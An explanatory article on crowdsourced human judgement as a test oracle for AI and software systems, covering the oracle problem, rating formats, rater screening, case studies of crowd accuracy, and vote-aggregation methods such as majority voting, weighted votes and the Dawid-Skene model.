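# Crowdsourced human judgement as a test oracle for AI systems

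## What is a test oracle, and why ask a crowd to be one?

A test oracle is any source a tester can use to learn whether a system's output for a given input is correct or acceptable. A table of known square roots can serve as the oracle for a calculator. No comparable reference exists for a program that summarises news articles, generates images from descriptions or refuses dangerous requests, so developers and researchers often ask people instead. They show the outputs to many raters, usually online and for a small payment, and combine the answers. An item is the output that a rater judges, or the pair of outputs if the job is to compare them. A verdict is one rater's judgement of an item, and a panel is the group of raters who judge the same item. A microtask is a short, self-contained judging job.

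### The oracle problem

The term goes back to a 1978 paper on program testing by William Howden. Testers long understood it narrowly. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, the author remembers learning that a test compares a result with an expected result, called the oracle.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) gives a more general definition. A test is a sequence of actions on a system and observations of its responses. An oracle D is a function that maps such a sequence to true (acceptable) or false, though it may have no answer for some sequences. The ground truth, G, is an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, D(a) ⇒ G(a), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct, G(a) ⇒ D(a). An unsound oracle misses faults, while an incomplete one raises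 false alarms.

A probabilistic test oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1, is closer to a human judge. If it is right more often than a coin flip would be, by some fixed margin, a tester can consult it repeatedly on the same case and become as confident as they like. Asking a panel of raters increases confidence in the same way, but only to the extent that the raters make their mistakes independently.

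The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect. Elaine Weyuker sharpened it in 1982 with the idea of "non-testable" programs, which people write because they do not already know the answer.

Testers who lack an answer key have several substitutes. One is a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. For example, pushing an element onto a stack that has room for it and then popping it off must give back the original stack. Testers can also derive an oracle from the documentation, an earlier version of the program, or a program that another team wrote independently for the same job. Some oracles are implicit, such as the rule that a crash is nearly always a fault, whatever the program is for. When none of these is available, a person has to judge the output. Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and counted 317 on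 specified oracles, 245 on derived ones, 76 on implicit ones and only 56 on coping without an automatic oracle. They also observe that most testers in industry have no formal specification and must check outputs by hand.

Metamorphic testing, a kind of derived oracle that T.Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, comes closest to removing the need to know the right answer. The tester states how the outputs should relate when the input changes in a known way. For a program p that computes the exponential function eˣ, the product p(0.3) × p(−0.3) must equal 1, because eᵃ × e⁻ᵃ = 1 for every a. If the product is 1.2, the tester knows the program is faulty without knowing the value of e⁰·³. However, a program that computes 2ˣ by mistake also satisfies the relation for every input, so passing the test does not show that any single output is right.

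Metamorphic testing is less clear-cut with language models. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) applied 36 metamorphic relations to three models in about 560,000 tests. One test asked GPT-4 whether one sentence follows from another. It answered "neutral" (no clear logical relation) for the original text and "entailment" (it follows) for a paraphrase. If the paraphrase kept the meaning, at least one answer had to be wrong, but the test could not show which. The researchers read the text themselves and judged "neutral" correct, because the man it described might have been playing at home rather than performing.

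They also compared the method with existing human labels for the original inputs. In roughly 27% of the tests, the relation held although the model's original output was wrong; in another 10%, the relation failed and the output was wrong. The metamorphic tests therefore flagged only about a quarter of the wrong original outputs, because wrong answers often stay wrong in the same way when the input changes a little. The three researchers checked more than 900 of the violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. Most of the false alarms came from transformations that had altered the input too much or too little. Metamorphic testing can thus screen for faults without labels, and it found some that the labels did not reveal, but the researchers still needed human judgement to measure how well it worked.

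### Why AI outputs lack an oracle

Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, names four properties of language models that make an answer key hard to write: their outputs are open-ended, one input can have several valid responses, the right response depends heavily on context, and the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. Two good summaries of the same report, for example, may have almost no sentences in common. Terragni adds that human labellers may not agree on what "correct" looks like.

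Conventional programs can also reject invalid inputs, a safeguard that neural networks lack. A square-root function can reject a negative number, but a network trained to name animals will name an animal even when given a photograph of a car. Riccio and Tonella (2022) use this contrast in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* to show why people are needed even to decide which inputs make sense.

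Machine-learning researchers have usually dealt with this by using a labelled test set, a collection of inputs with the desired output attached to each. Seca (2021) states in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* that the data is the oracle in machine learning. The labels are verdicts that a human oracle gave earlier, and they can be mistaken.

Liem and Panichella (2020), in *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them*, looked for such mistakes in ImageNet, a collection of millions of internet pictures labelled by a crowd. They ran four well-known image classifiers on 50,000 pictures from its most widely used benchmark, which gives each picture one of a thousand labels. For 2,269 pictures (4.5%), none of the classifiers had the official label among its top five guesses. Some of these failures were due more to the labels than to the classifiers. One picture is labelled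 "bucket", but all four classifiers answered "baseball" with full confidence, and the baseball is the more prominent object. The benchmark also treats "laptop" and "notebook" as separate classes, and the classifiers confused this pair most often. In one case, the standard cropping had removed the object and left a white patch.

The 2,269 pictures are only suspected labelling errors. The four classifiers were two pairs of closely related models trained on the same data, so they could easily make the same mistakes, and Liem and Panichella say that deciding which oracle issues are harmful always takes human judgement. Their result still shows that a model's score on a test set depends partly on the people who labelled the set.

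Someone must therefore judge, either beforehand or afterwards, and asking a crowd to do it has practical advantages. *Making Better Use of the Crowd* (Vaughan, 2018) describes how researchers first used online workers to produce training labels quickly and cheaply, then began using them to evaluate models for which no clear ground truth exists. Barr and colleagues had already listed crowdsourcing as a way to cope without an oracle, based on early experiments that found it feasible if the crowd could understand the problem. A panel can also outvote one careless member. When the question is how an output strikes people, a wider sample of people can answer it better than one specialist. However, a crowd can judge only a limited number of outputs. Terragni argues that real confidence in a language model often requires tests on millions of inputs, and that hiring enough people to label them is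 often not feasible.

### Three kinds of item

How well a crowd can stand in for a missing oracle depends on what it has to judge. Some items have a right answer that isn't known yet, and the only difficulty is the effort it takes to find it. For example, a claim is true or false whatever the raters think, so if two raters disagree about whether it is true, one of them is wrong.

For other items, the right answer depends on what people see. Software engineers test image classifiers by taking a picture with a known label, say a handwritten 7, and altering it slightly to try to make the classifier get it wrong. They assume that the altered picture still shows a 7, but only people can judge whether it does. Riccio and Tonella therefore call a test input valid if a human can confidently assign it a label from the system's domain, and they had 220 crowd raters check the output of five programs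 that alter pictures this way. All five could produce valid pictures, but the original label was not always still correct. Automatic validators, which flag pictures unlike the training data, matched the human verdict 78% of the time. A single rater can still misread a picture or press the wrong key, but if a panel of attentive raters disagrees, the picture has most likely become ambiguous, which is what the tester wanted to know.

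Some items, such as "Is this reply offensive?", have no single right answer. Two careful people can understand the same reply equally well and disagree without either being wrong. A majority vote on such an item shows how opinion divides in that panel. In Barr and colleagues' terms, the item has no single ground truth, G, against which the oracle could be sound or complete.

Whether an item has a known answer depends on the question as much as on the output. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), 550 American adults first rated the attractiveness of faces in photographs and in pictures made by image generators, with about 20 ratings for each picture. They then saw the same pictures again and had to say which were real. The researchers could pay a bonus for accuracy on the second task because they knew which pictures were real, but they couldn't do so for the attractiveness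 ratings, which have no correct answer.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of an image generator follows instructions better than the old one. The developer first chooses a list of prompts and, for each prompt, pictures from both versions. If every prompt asks for a portrait, the result won't show which version is better at drawing the right number of objects. If the pictures are hand-picked, they will favor whichever version the picker prefers. Sampling within categories, following a plan registered in advance, guards against both problems. The researchers in the beauty study selected their 1,374 pictures this way.

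Unclear wording of the question can make a rater's verdicts inconsistent. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which compares two ways to get better pictures from text-to-image models, relied on people to pass or fail the pictures. One rater passed some cut watermelons as pink and failed others, because whether a fruit that is green outside and pink inside counts as pink is a matter of convention. Written rules settled the question. Raters in that study could also be consistent, and when 100 pictures were judged again three and a half days later, 96 of the verdicts were the same. Written rules make verdicts more consistent, but they do not guarantee that the generator's users would draw the line in the same place.

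The developer must also decide what form the rater's answer takes. Pass or fail is the quickest. For the prompt "a photo of four cakes and three chairs", from the same study, a rater counts the objects and presses a key, and the developer can calculate a failure rate directly from the verdicts. But the verdicts don't record how wrong a picture is, so one with four cakes and two chairs fails just as a picture of a dog does.

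A rating scale records differences of degree. In *PainterBench* (2026), a test of how inventively language models can draw, 1,254 raters scored drawings on two five-point questions, in batches of 30. The median batch took 3 minutes 21 seconds, or less than seven seconds a drawing. Ratings are therefore quick to collect, but one person may give a 3 where another would give a 4, and averaging the scores assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

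Pairwise comparison, in which the rater sees two outputs and says which is better, removes the need for a shared scale and can pick up differences too small to change a five-point score. *Dynamic Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance via Online Feedback* (2025) used it with 60 raters, who could also choose neither picture. For one set of prompts they gave an overall preference, and for another they picked the picture that better matched the number of objects in the prompt. Both tasks used the same format, but only the counting task has a right answer. Pairwise comparison doesn't show how good either output is, so a bad picture can win against a worse one. The work also grows quickly with the number of systems, from one pair per prompt for two systems to 45 for ten.

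Raters can instead mark errors, by outlining a deformed chair in an image or highlighting a false sentence in a summary. This is the format that shows a developer what to fix. Marking errors is slow, and the results are hard to combine because two raters may draw different boundaries around the same fault or count one fault as two. It is also unclear whether a rater judged an unmarked passage to be sound or skipped it.

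When raters pick from a list of labels, the list itself affects the verdict. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024), raters could assign a handwritten digit to any of the ten classes or say it was not a digit. ImageNet's thousand classes would not fit on a screen, so for those images raters chose from the expected class, the eight classes that the classifier under test predicted most often, and two "something else" options.

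Researchers usually recruit raters through a platform. Vaughan describes the process on Amazon Mechanical Turk, then the platform researchers used most (its closure is discussed later). The requester posts the task with a price and may admit only workers from a given country, or only those whose past requesters approved, say, 97% of their work. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) recruited on Prolific and accepted only people who had evaluated AI systems before. Experienced raters need less instruction, but they may notice flaws that an ordinary user would never see. This matters little when the task is to count chairs, but a good deal when it is a question of taste. *PainterBench* used a small pilot to set its pay at $13.50 an hour, or about 75 cents for the median batch.

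To catch raters who are guessing, the developer mixes in gold questions, items whose answer is already known. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), a study of image generators that draw both meanings of an ambiguous word at once, combined gold questions with several other checks. It put raters through training and an examination before they started, then used hidden gold questions, a daily limit on tasks and a block triggered by response times. Gold questions work best where a right answer exists. For offensiveness, a developer can plant only extreme cases, which show whether a rater is paying attention but not whether they judge borderline cases well.

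Software has to make sure that every item gets its full panel of raters. The Prolific study divided its pictures into bundles of about 100, enough for a 25-minute session, so that the bundles covered every combination of prompt and method exactly three times. Raters were paid only if they finished the whole bundle. This keeps the panels complete, but it also gives tired raters a reason to click through to the end without judging carefully.

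Aggregation turns the verdicts on each item into one result. Barr and colleagues describe a rule from fault-tolerant computing that can also be applied to people. In the original setting, k independently written programs run side by side, and the system accepts the most common output if at least t of them produced it. For a panel of three, t = 2 means a majority and t = 3 means unanimity. A higher t makes the accepted verdicts more reliable but leaves more items without one. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, 1,436 raters gave 438,667 verdicts on 104,450 pictures, a little over four per picture, and about 9,500 pictures ended without an aggregated result. Leaving such pictures out of the final score can distort it, since they are probably the hard ones. Ratings are instead combined with an average or a median, and comparisons with a share of wins, which requires deciding how to count ties.

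When the developer reports the result, readers need the exact question, the number of raters per item, the pay, the screening and the amount of data discarded. Most reports also give a figure for agreement between raters, which can be misleading. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* reports that all raters gave the same answer on 80.3% of the pictures that received at least one vote. That definition would count a picture judged by only one person as full agreement, although the design called for three raters. Chance also inflates such figures. If three raters each pass nine pictures in ten at random, they will still agree unanimously on 73% of the pictures.

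## How well have crowds done as test oracles?

The most direct way to measure a crowd's accuracy is to give it items whose answers the tester already knows and count its mistakes. Two groups of software engineers did this in the early 2010s. Other researchers have used crowds to judge outputs without an answer key, which makes mistakes harder to define.

### Extra testers for a text classifier

A program that sorts messages for one family or one office has only a few users who could check its work. In 2011, Shinsel, Kulesza and colleagues measured how much a few extra testers would help, in *Mini-Crowdsourcing End-User Assessment of Intelligent Assistants*. They trained a classifier to file newsgroup messages under computers, religion, cars or motorcycles, and 85% to 88% of its choices matched the newsgroup where the message had appeared. They gave 48 students, none in computer science, ten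 minutes with each of four sets of just under 200 messages to find as many of the classifier's mistakes as they could. Each student worked alone on one set. For the other three, the screen also showed the verdicts of one, six or eleven people who had tested the same messages in an earlier study.

Students working alone found an average of 12.7 of about 28 mistakes. The total rose to 17.0 with one earlier tester, 21.8 with six and 24.1 with eleven. The first earlier tester raised the total by about four, each of the next five by about one, and each of the last five by about half of one. The gains had to shrink eventually because the number of mistakes was limited, but they also shrank because the earlier testers had worked separately and often found the same ones.

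That duplication made the verdicts more reliable. Where the earlier testers disagreed about a message, the researchers took the majority view. The verdicts matched the answer key 88% of the time with one tester, 91% with six and 94% with eleven. Some of the remaining 6% may be errors in the answer key, because people sometimes post about motorcycles in a group for cars.

However, the average number of wrong predictions that the testers passed as correct rose from 3.1 with one tester to 8.2 with six, then fell to 6.9 with eleven. Shinsel and colleagues attribute the peak to how the testers spread their effort. One tester judged only 26% of the predictions, and so had few chances to approve a wrong one. Six testers covered 72% but overlapped so little that there was often nobody to outvote a mistaken approval. Eleven testers covered 80%, so most of the additional verdicts fell on predictions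 that someone had already judged. A developer who spreads a few raters thinly over many items can therefore end up with more wrong outputs marked "correct" than a single rater would leave, even though the average verdict is better.

The software could provide some of the benefit without any crowd by sorting the messages so that the classifier's least confident predictions came first. Students who used this sorting found about as many mistakes as other students did with the next larger crowd. Sorting helped less with mistakes the classifier made confidently, and the larger crowds caught more of those.

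### Checking a program against its documentation

Tools can write tests for a program automatically by running it and recording whatever it returns as the expected result, in a line called an assertion. They can't check whether that result is correct. If a faulty addition function always returns 0, the tool writes an assertion that 5 + 3 is 0, and the test passes. *CrowdOracles* (Pastore, Mariani and Fraser, 2013) reports the results of paying online raters to find wrong assertions by comparing them with the program's documentation.

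Each microtask showed a short Java test, with the documentation for every method one click away. For each assertion, the rater chose one of four answers: it is correct, the documentation doesn't give enough information to judge it, it is wrong and should be removed, or it is wrong and should be replaced with a correct one, which the rater supplied. The simple cases were 50 assertions about Stack, a well-documented Java class in which the researchers had planted faults. The hard cases were only seven assertions, about classes with known bugs, more complicated interfaces and less helpful documentation.

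The researchers first opened the job to anyone, posting four of the 21 simple tests and collecting 50 responses to each. Raters chose the wrong answer 62% of the time. They recognised only 20% of the wrong assertions as wrong, below the 25% expected from picking among the four answers at random. The job had evidently attracted people who could not do it.

The researchers then added a short qualification exam that raters had to pass before accepting paid work. It contained three small tests, one correct and two wrong. Each right judgement earned 20 points and each successful repair of a wrong test another 20. The pass mark was 60 out of 100, so a rater who judged all three tests correctly passed without repairing any. Qualified raters were wrong on 10% of the simple judgements and 31% of the hard ones. The fall from 62% to 10% may not be entirely due to the exam, because the unqualified raters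 had seen only four of the simple tests, and those may not have been typical.

The exam also slowed the responses. Without it, 20 responses to a test typically arrived within four hours. With it, the median wait was four days for five responses, 17 days for ten and 26 days for fifteen. Far fewer people were eligible to respond, and the pay was still low, at 15 to 20 cents for most tests.

Pastore and colleagues next combined the verdicts using a voting threshold like the one in the previous section, but set as a share of the panel. If no answer reached the threshold, the panel made no decision. They collected 20 responses to each test and simulated smaller panels by drawing from these at random 100 times. The results below are for a threshold of 60%.

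| Raters per assertion | Simple: right | Simple: no decision | Simple: wrong | Hard: right | Hard: no decision | Hard: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% | 52.3% | 15.0% | 32.7% |
| 10 | 92.7% | 5.6% | 1.6% | 53.1% | 19.0% | 27.9% |
| 15 | 94.0% | 5.1% | 0.9% | 52.9% | 18.6% | 28.6% |
| 20 | 94.0% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 57.1% | 14.3% | 28.6% |

On the simple cases, extra raters eliminated wrong decisions, because there were always enough competent people to outvote a mistake. On the hard cases, they made almost no difference. The 28.6% in the bottom row is two assertions out of seven, so the exact figure means little, but one test shows how a whole panel could go wrong. It created a hash table, a structure for storing data, with an "initial capacity" of 174, and then asserted that the capacity was 3. Raters expected 174, which is how Java's own version of the class behaves.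 This library uses the number only to estimate a capacity, and 3 was correct. Adding raters who read the same misleading documentation mostly adds votes for the same wrong answer, for reasons the next section explains.

A stricter threshold was not much protection either. With 20 raters and a threshold of 90%, the panels decided only two of the seven hard assertions, one correctly and one incorrectly. In the incorrect decision, at least 18 of the 20 raters must have agreed on the wrong answer, though all had passed the exam.

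Raters still caught 78% of the faulty assertions in the hard cases, because they tended to call an assertion wrong when they were unsure. This also led to many false alarms. Only 57% of the assertions they rejected were actually wrong, compared with 89% in the simple cases. For a tester looking for bugs, false alarms are usually better than missed faults. When raters did replace a wrong assertion, their replacement was right 87% of the time in simple cases and 95% in hard ones, perhaps because only good programmers spotted the hard ones.

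When the paid work has no right answers, an exam, like gold questions, can test raters only on easy cases. Srinivasan and Chander (2019), in *Crowdsourcing in the Absence of Ground Truth*, wanted a crowd to read transcripts of distressed people's online conversations and judge what those people were feeling. They excluded 79 people with no experience in fields such as counselling or nursing, then seven more who misread at least one of three deliberately easy examples.

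### Pictures that a program has altered

Crowds suit the test images described in the previous section partly because raters need no expertise to read a handwritten digit. Riccio and Tonella showed each altered picture to two raters, included an attention check in every survey, and required raters to have an approval rate above 95%. The two raters agreed on whether a picture was valid for 93% to 99% of the handwritten digits, depending on the program that had altered them. For small, blurry photographs of house numbers, they agreed on only 68% to 76%.

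Raters' verdicts revealed a fault in the test generators that would otherwise have looked like a fault in the classifier. Raters accepted 90% of the house numbers produced by a program called Sinvad as valid, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed the original digit. For example, one of its altered 5s looked like a 1 to people. A classifier that read it as a 1 would have been right, but a tester relying on the original label would have recorded an error.

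People also noticed things that the automatic validators missed. The validators rejected nearly all the black-and-white house numbers generated by DeepJanus, another generator, because the training photographs were in colour. Raters could still read 61% of them. The validators made the opposite error with some of Sinvad's larger images, accepting pictures with familiar textures that looked to people like meaningless patches. The researchers treated the two raters' agreed verdict as the ground truth, although two hurried people can both misread a blurry photograph.

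The weak point of the design is that two raters can tie, which a third rater would have prevented. Riccio and Tonella discarded every picture on which the pair disagreed about validity, including ten of the 20 larger images from Sinvad. The raters judged six of the other ten valid, which the researchers report as 60%. Both raters accepted only 30% of the full 20, and the true figure could be as high as 80% if all the disputed pictures were valid.

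*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* also used pairs of raters, 364 people in all, but kept disputed pictures in the total when calculating the percentage that were valid. Its percentages are therefore lower than they would have been under the earlier rule, and the two sets can't be compared directly. In one condition, a house-number classifier misread 95 pictures that a diffusion model (a kind of image generator) had made to show particular digits. Without the crowd, all 95 would have counted as errors found by the generator. Both raters accepted only 22 of the pictures as house numbers, and just four of those still showed the intended digit.

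### Planting an answer

Some questions have no answer key until a researcher builds one into the task. A topic model sorts the words in a large collection of documents into topics, which are lists of words that tend to appear together. A newspaper archive has no correct list of topics, so researchers had usually scored these models by held-out likelihood, the probability a model gives to documents it has not seen. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested whether the topics made sense to people.

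Raters saw the five most probable words in a topic, plus an intruder that was improbable in that topic but common in another, and tried to pick out the intruder. It is easy to find among "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig", "cow" and "apple". Eight raters did each job, and a topic's score was the share of them who picked the intruder. One political topic contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". The topic scored badly because seven of the eight raters picked "taxis", which the model had put in the topic, instead of the planted word.

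In a second task, raters read the title and first few sentences of a document and saw four topics. Three were the topics the model had given the most weight in that document, and the fourth was an intruder with little weight. For each rater, the researchers took the logarithm of the model's weight for the true intruder, subtracted the logarithm of its weight for the topic the rater picked as the intruder, and averaged the results. The best possible score is zero, and scores fall further below zero the more weight the model gave the topics that raters wrongly picked. An encyclopaedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored well, while the article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce, scored poorly.

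Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, usually had the best held-out likelihood but did worst with the raters. Across the models, better likelihood tended to go with less coherent topics. A developer choosing by likelihood alone would often have picked the model that people found harder to understand.

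The intruder tasks may have scored the correlated model a little too low. Its topics are related, so a word planted from one can fit naturally into another, and a rater may miss it even though the topic it was added to is coherent. Careless raters can also cause a low score, although eight people are unlikely to be careless about the same topics. Still, the method lets researchers study perception by scoring raters on a question with a definite answer, and they don't have to decide what a coherence of 3 out of 5 would mean.

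### Tags for pictures of people

There is no such device for judging whether a description is fair. Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms*, ran 597 standardised portraits through six commercial services that tag photographs with descriptive words. The researchers, rather than a crowd, grouped the tags by theme. Gender was straightforward to check because the database recorded how each person identified. One service, Imagga, gave mostly masculine tags to 465 people and mostly feminine tags to one, although 307 of the 597 were women. There was nothing to check a tag such as "attractive" against. The researchers could still count who received which tags. Another service, Clarifai, applied "intelligence" to 55 people, 53 of them men. Such counts show that a service treats groups differently, but not which tags it should have used.

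In *What Makes an Image Tagger Fair* (Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2019), the same group then showed a crowd of 320 American raters one portrait each, with two lists of tags. One list came from Clarifai and the other from crowd workers, but the raters weren't told which was which. The study asked them which list would be fairer if a dating site used it to search profiles. Overall, 67% chose the human list, 31% chose Clarifai's and the rest couldn't tell.

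The results varied a lot between portraits. The human list won for six of the eight, with 65% to 93% of the votes, but got 48% for the attractive white woman and only 28% for the attractive white man. Raters may apply a different standard of fairness to attractive white people, or they may simply have preferred the kinder list. The human list for the attractive white man included "angry" and "messy hair", while Clarifai's had "friendly" and "fine-looking". The study can't separate these explanations because it used only one portrait for each combination of race, gender and attractiveness, and every portrait had its own pair of lists. To separate them, the researchers would have to show the same lists with different faces.

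It is also unclear how many raters were judging fairness. In a pilot, only five of 80 chose Clarifai's list, largely because it had tagged women as "man" and "child". The researchers removed the gender and age tags from both lists so that raters would think about more than accuracy, but two-thirds of the explanations in the main experiment still mentioned it. Others mentioned whether the tags were objective, and raters disagreed about whether subjective tags were unfair or what a dating site needs. The 67% reflects what these raters preferred in this setting, and a different scenario or definition of fairness could have changed it.

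### Ranking systems as experts do

A developer who only wants to know which system is best can tolerate some wrong verdicts if the systems are still ranked correctly. Nowak and Rüger (2010), in *How Reliable are Annotations via Crowdsourcing*, tested this with entries to ImageCLEF, a competition for programs that label photographs. Nineteen teams had submitted 74 entries, each choosing among 53 concepts such as "indoor" or "snow". Eleven experts from a research institute supplied complete sets of labels for 99 of the photographs. Nine raters on Mechanical Turk labelled each of the same photographs for 5 cents apiece, and the researchers discarded 94 of the 891 responses for leaving compulsory questions blank. They then scored all 74 entries against the experts' majority labels and again against the crowd's.

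They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the order is identical, −1 if it is reversed and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Tau was 0.92 and 0.93 on two measures that assess one concept at a time, and 0.81 on a third that assesses each photograph as a whole and gives partial credit for near misses. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.93 means that roughly one pair of entries in 30 is in a different order in the two rankings, and 0.81 means about one pair in ten. On the third measure, the rankings did not match according to a second statistical test.

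Experts also differ from one another, so the fair comparison is with a single expert. On the three measures, ranking the entries by one expert's labels gave an average tau of 0.93, 0.91 and 0.95 with the experts' combined ranking, compared with 0.81, 0.92 and 0.93 for the crowd's majority. The crowd's majority was therefore clearly worse than one expert on the first measure and about as good on the other two.

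The rankings matched this well even though the crowd and the experts disagreed about some concepts. Nowak and Rüger wondered whether this meant that the scoring measures were not sensitive enough. A simpler explanation is that a wrong label often lowers every entry's score by about the same amount, which leaves the order unchanged. The order could change if the raters' mistakes favoured one system. Even when the rankings match, the individual labels may be too unreliable for other uses, such as finding out which photographs a program gets wrong.

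### When the crowd was useful

Crowds did best when raters could see everything they needed to answer. Chang and colleagues removed proper nouns from their documents because early trials had required too much encyclopaedic knowledge. Shinsel and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people deciphered words from scanned print. Once five people agreed on a word, they were right 96% of the time. By contrast, at least 18 of 20 qualified raters got the hard Java assertion wrong. The scanned words were on the screen to read, but the documentation for the hard cases could leave out or obscure what a rater needed to know.

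Raters also needed instructions that covered difficult cases. In the ImageCLEF study, the experts had definitions and example photographs for every concept, while the crowd had four short rules. The crowd agreed poorly about the season in which a photograph was taken. The experts had learned to answer "no visual season" when they couldn't tell from the picture, and Nowak and Rüger suspect that the crowd guessed. If nine people guessed "summer" because the sky was blue, there would be a strong majority for something the photograph doesn't show.

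When a task needs an uncommon skill, testing raters for it is worth the delay, but it removes much of the speed that makes crowds attractive. The first 495 ImageCLEF responses took less than six and a half hours to collect, compared with weeks for the qualified Java programmers. Many language model answers are more like the Java assertions than the ImageCLEF photographs, because judging them takes specialist knowledge. A rater can see whether a medical answer is clear and polite, but needs medical knowledge to judge whether the dose is right, and fluent writing can make it hard for raters to notice that they lack that knowledge.

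## How do many verdicts become one when there is a right answer?

When an item has a right answer, the best aggregation rule is the one that finds it most often. The mathematics of voting explains why extra raters eliminated wrong decisions on the simple Java assertions but made little difference on the hard ones.

### Majority vote

The simplest rule is to take the answer that most of the panel gave. In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when this improves on a single judge. His jury theorem assumes an odd number of equally accurate voters who choose between two answers and err independently. If each voter is right more than half the time, the majority is right more often than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right less than half the time, the majority does worse than a single voter, and gets worse as the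 group grows.

If three raters are each right 70% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.343. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.441, because any one of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right about 78% of the time. The same calculation gives 84% for five raters and 92% for eleven. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time with three raters and only 25% with eleven.

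Real raters often make the same mistakes. Suppose each rater is right 80% of the time on four items in five, but only 30% of the time on the fifth, which is misleading. Each rater's average is 70%. A panel of eleven gets 99% of the ordinary items right and 8% of the misleading ones. Its overall accuracy is 81%, compared with 92% if each rater were right 70% of the time on every item. More raters don't help, because a very large panel gets every ordinary item right and every misleading item wrong, for an overall accuracy of 80%. The hard Java assertions probably included misleading items.

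*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a case where the majority did worse than its average member. Art professionals guessed the market prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly placing it above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. The professionals knew that expensive works are rare, so each of them sensibly leaned towards a low price when in doubt. A vote counts that shared knowledge again for every person who has it, which pushes the majority too far towards low prices.

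A developer can also call items with narrow majorities inconclusive. The following results assume five independent raters who are each right 70% of the time.

| Matching verdicts required | Right | Wrong | Inconclusive | Right, among decided items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 84% | 16% | 0% | 84% |
| 4 of 5 | 53% | 3% | 44% | 94% |
| 5 of 5 | 17% | 0.2% | 83% | 99% |

Requiring four matching verdicts cuts wrong decisions by about four-fifths but leaves nearly half the items undecided. This may be worthwhile if the developer can send the undecided items to another judge, such as an expert or a second panel.

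A strict threshold protects much less against shared errors than against independent ones. If eleven raters made independent mistakes and the developer required nine to agree, about one decision in 500 would be wrong. With the mixture of ordinary and misleading items described above, about one in nine would be wrong. The raters' average accuracy is 70% in both cases, so a developer who knew only that figure could not tell which error rate to expect.

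### Weighing raters by their accuracy

Majority vote gives every rater equal weight, which wastes information when some raters are much better than others. Suppose one rater who is right 90% of the time says an output fails, while two raters who are each right 60% of the time say it passes. If the output really fails, the chance of getting these three verdicts is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If it really passes, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036, a quarter as large. So if passes and fails are equally common overall, the odds are 4 to 1 that the output fails and the majority is wrong.

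Multiplying odds gives the same answer. A rater who is right with probability p multiplies the odds of the answer they gave by p / (1 − p), which is 9 for the best rater and 1.5 for each of the others. The odds of a fail are then 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the result is a weighted vote in which each rater's weight is log(p / (1 − p)). It takes six of the weaker raters to outvote the strong one. A rater who is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one who is right 30% of the time has a negative weight, because their "pass" is evidence of a fail.

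In this calculation, opposing verdicts from equally accurate raters cancel out, so a narrow majority is weak evidence. A three-to-two vote is exactly as reliable as one rater's verdict.

The odds also depend on how common failures are. If only one output in ten fails, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the same three verdicts raise them to 4 to 9, so the output probably passes after all. The decision to accept it also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a failure is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to accept an output only when the chance that it fails is below 1 in 21.

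*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) traces this kind of optimal weighting to work by Nitzan and Paroush in 1982. The weighting requires each rater's error rate, which a developer can measure directly only on questions with known answers, called gold questions. A short test gives an imprecise estimate. For example, a rater who is right 80% of the time will usually score between 14 and 18 on a test of 20 questions.

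### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate observers' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They were concerned with patient records, where different observers may record the same fact differently. Walter and Irwig point out that treating the senior doctor as always right biases the estimates of the other observers' error rates, because it counts the senior doctor's mistakes as theirs.

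The developer knows neither the right answers nor how often each rater makes each kind of mistake, and needs one to work out the other. Dawid and Skene start with a guess at the answers, use it to estimate each rater's error rates, and then use those rates to work out the probable answers. They repeat the last two steps until the results stop changing.

They describe each rater with a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each possible true answer and a column for each answer the rater might give. *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hypothetical rater who answers "true" to 80% of true claims and 30% of false claims, and "false" to the rest. A confusion matrix can therefore distinguish someone who misses faults from someone who raises false alarms, even if both make the same number of mistakes.

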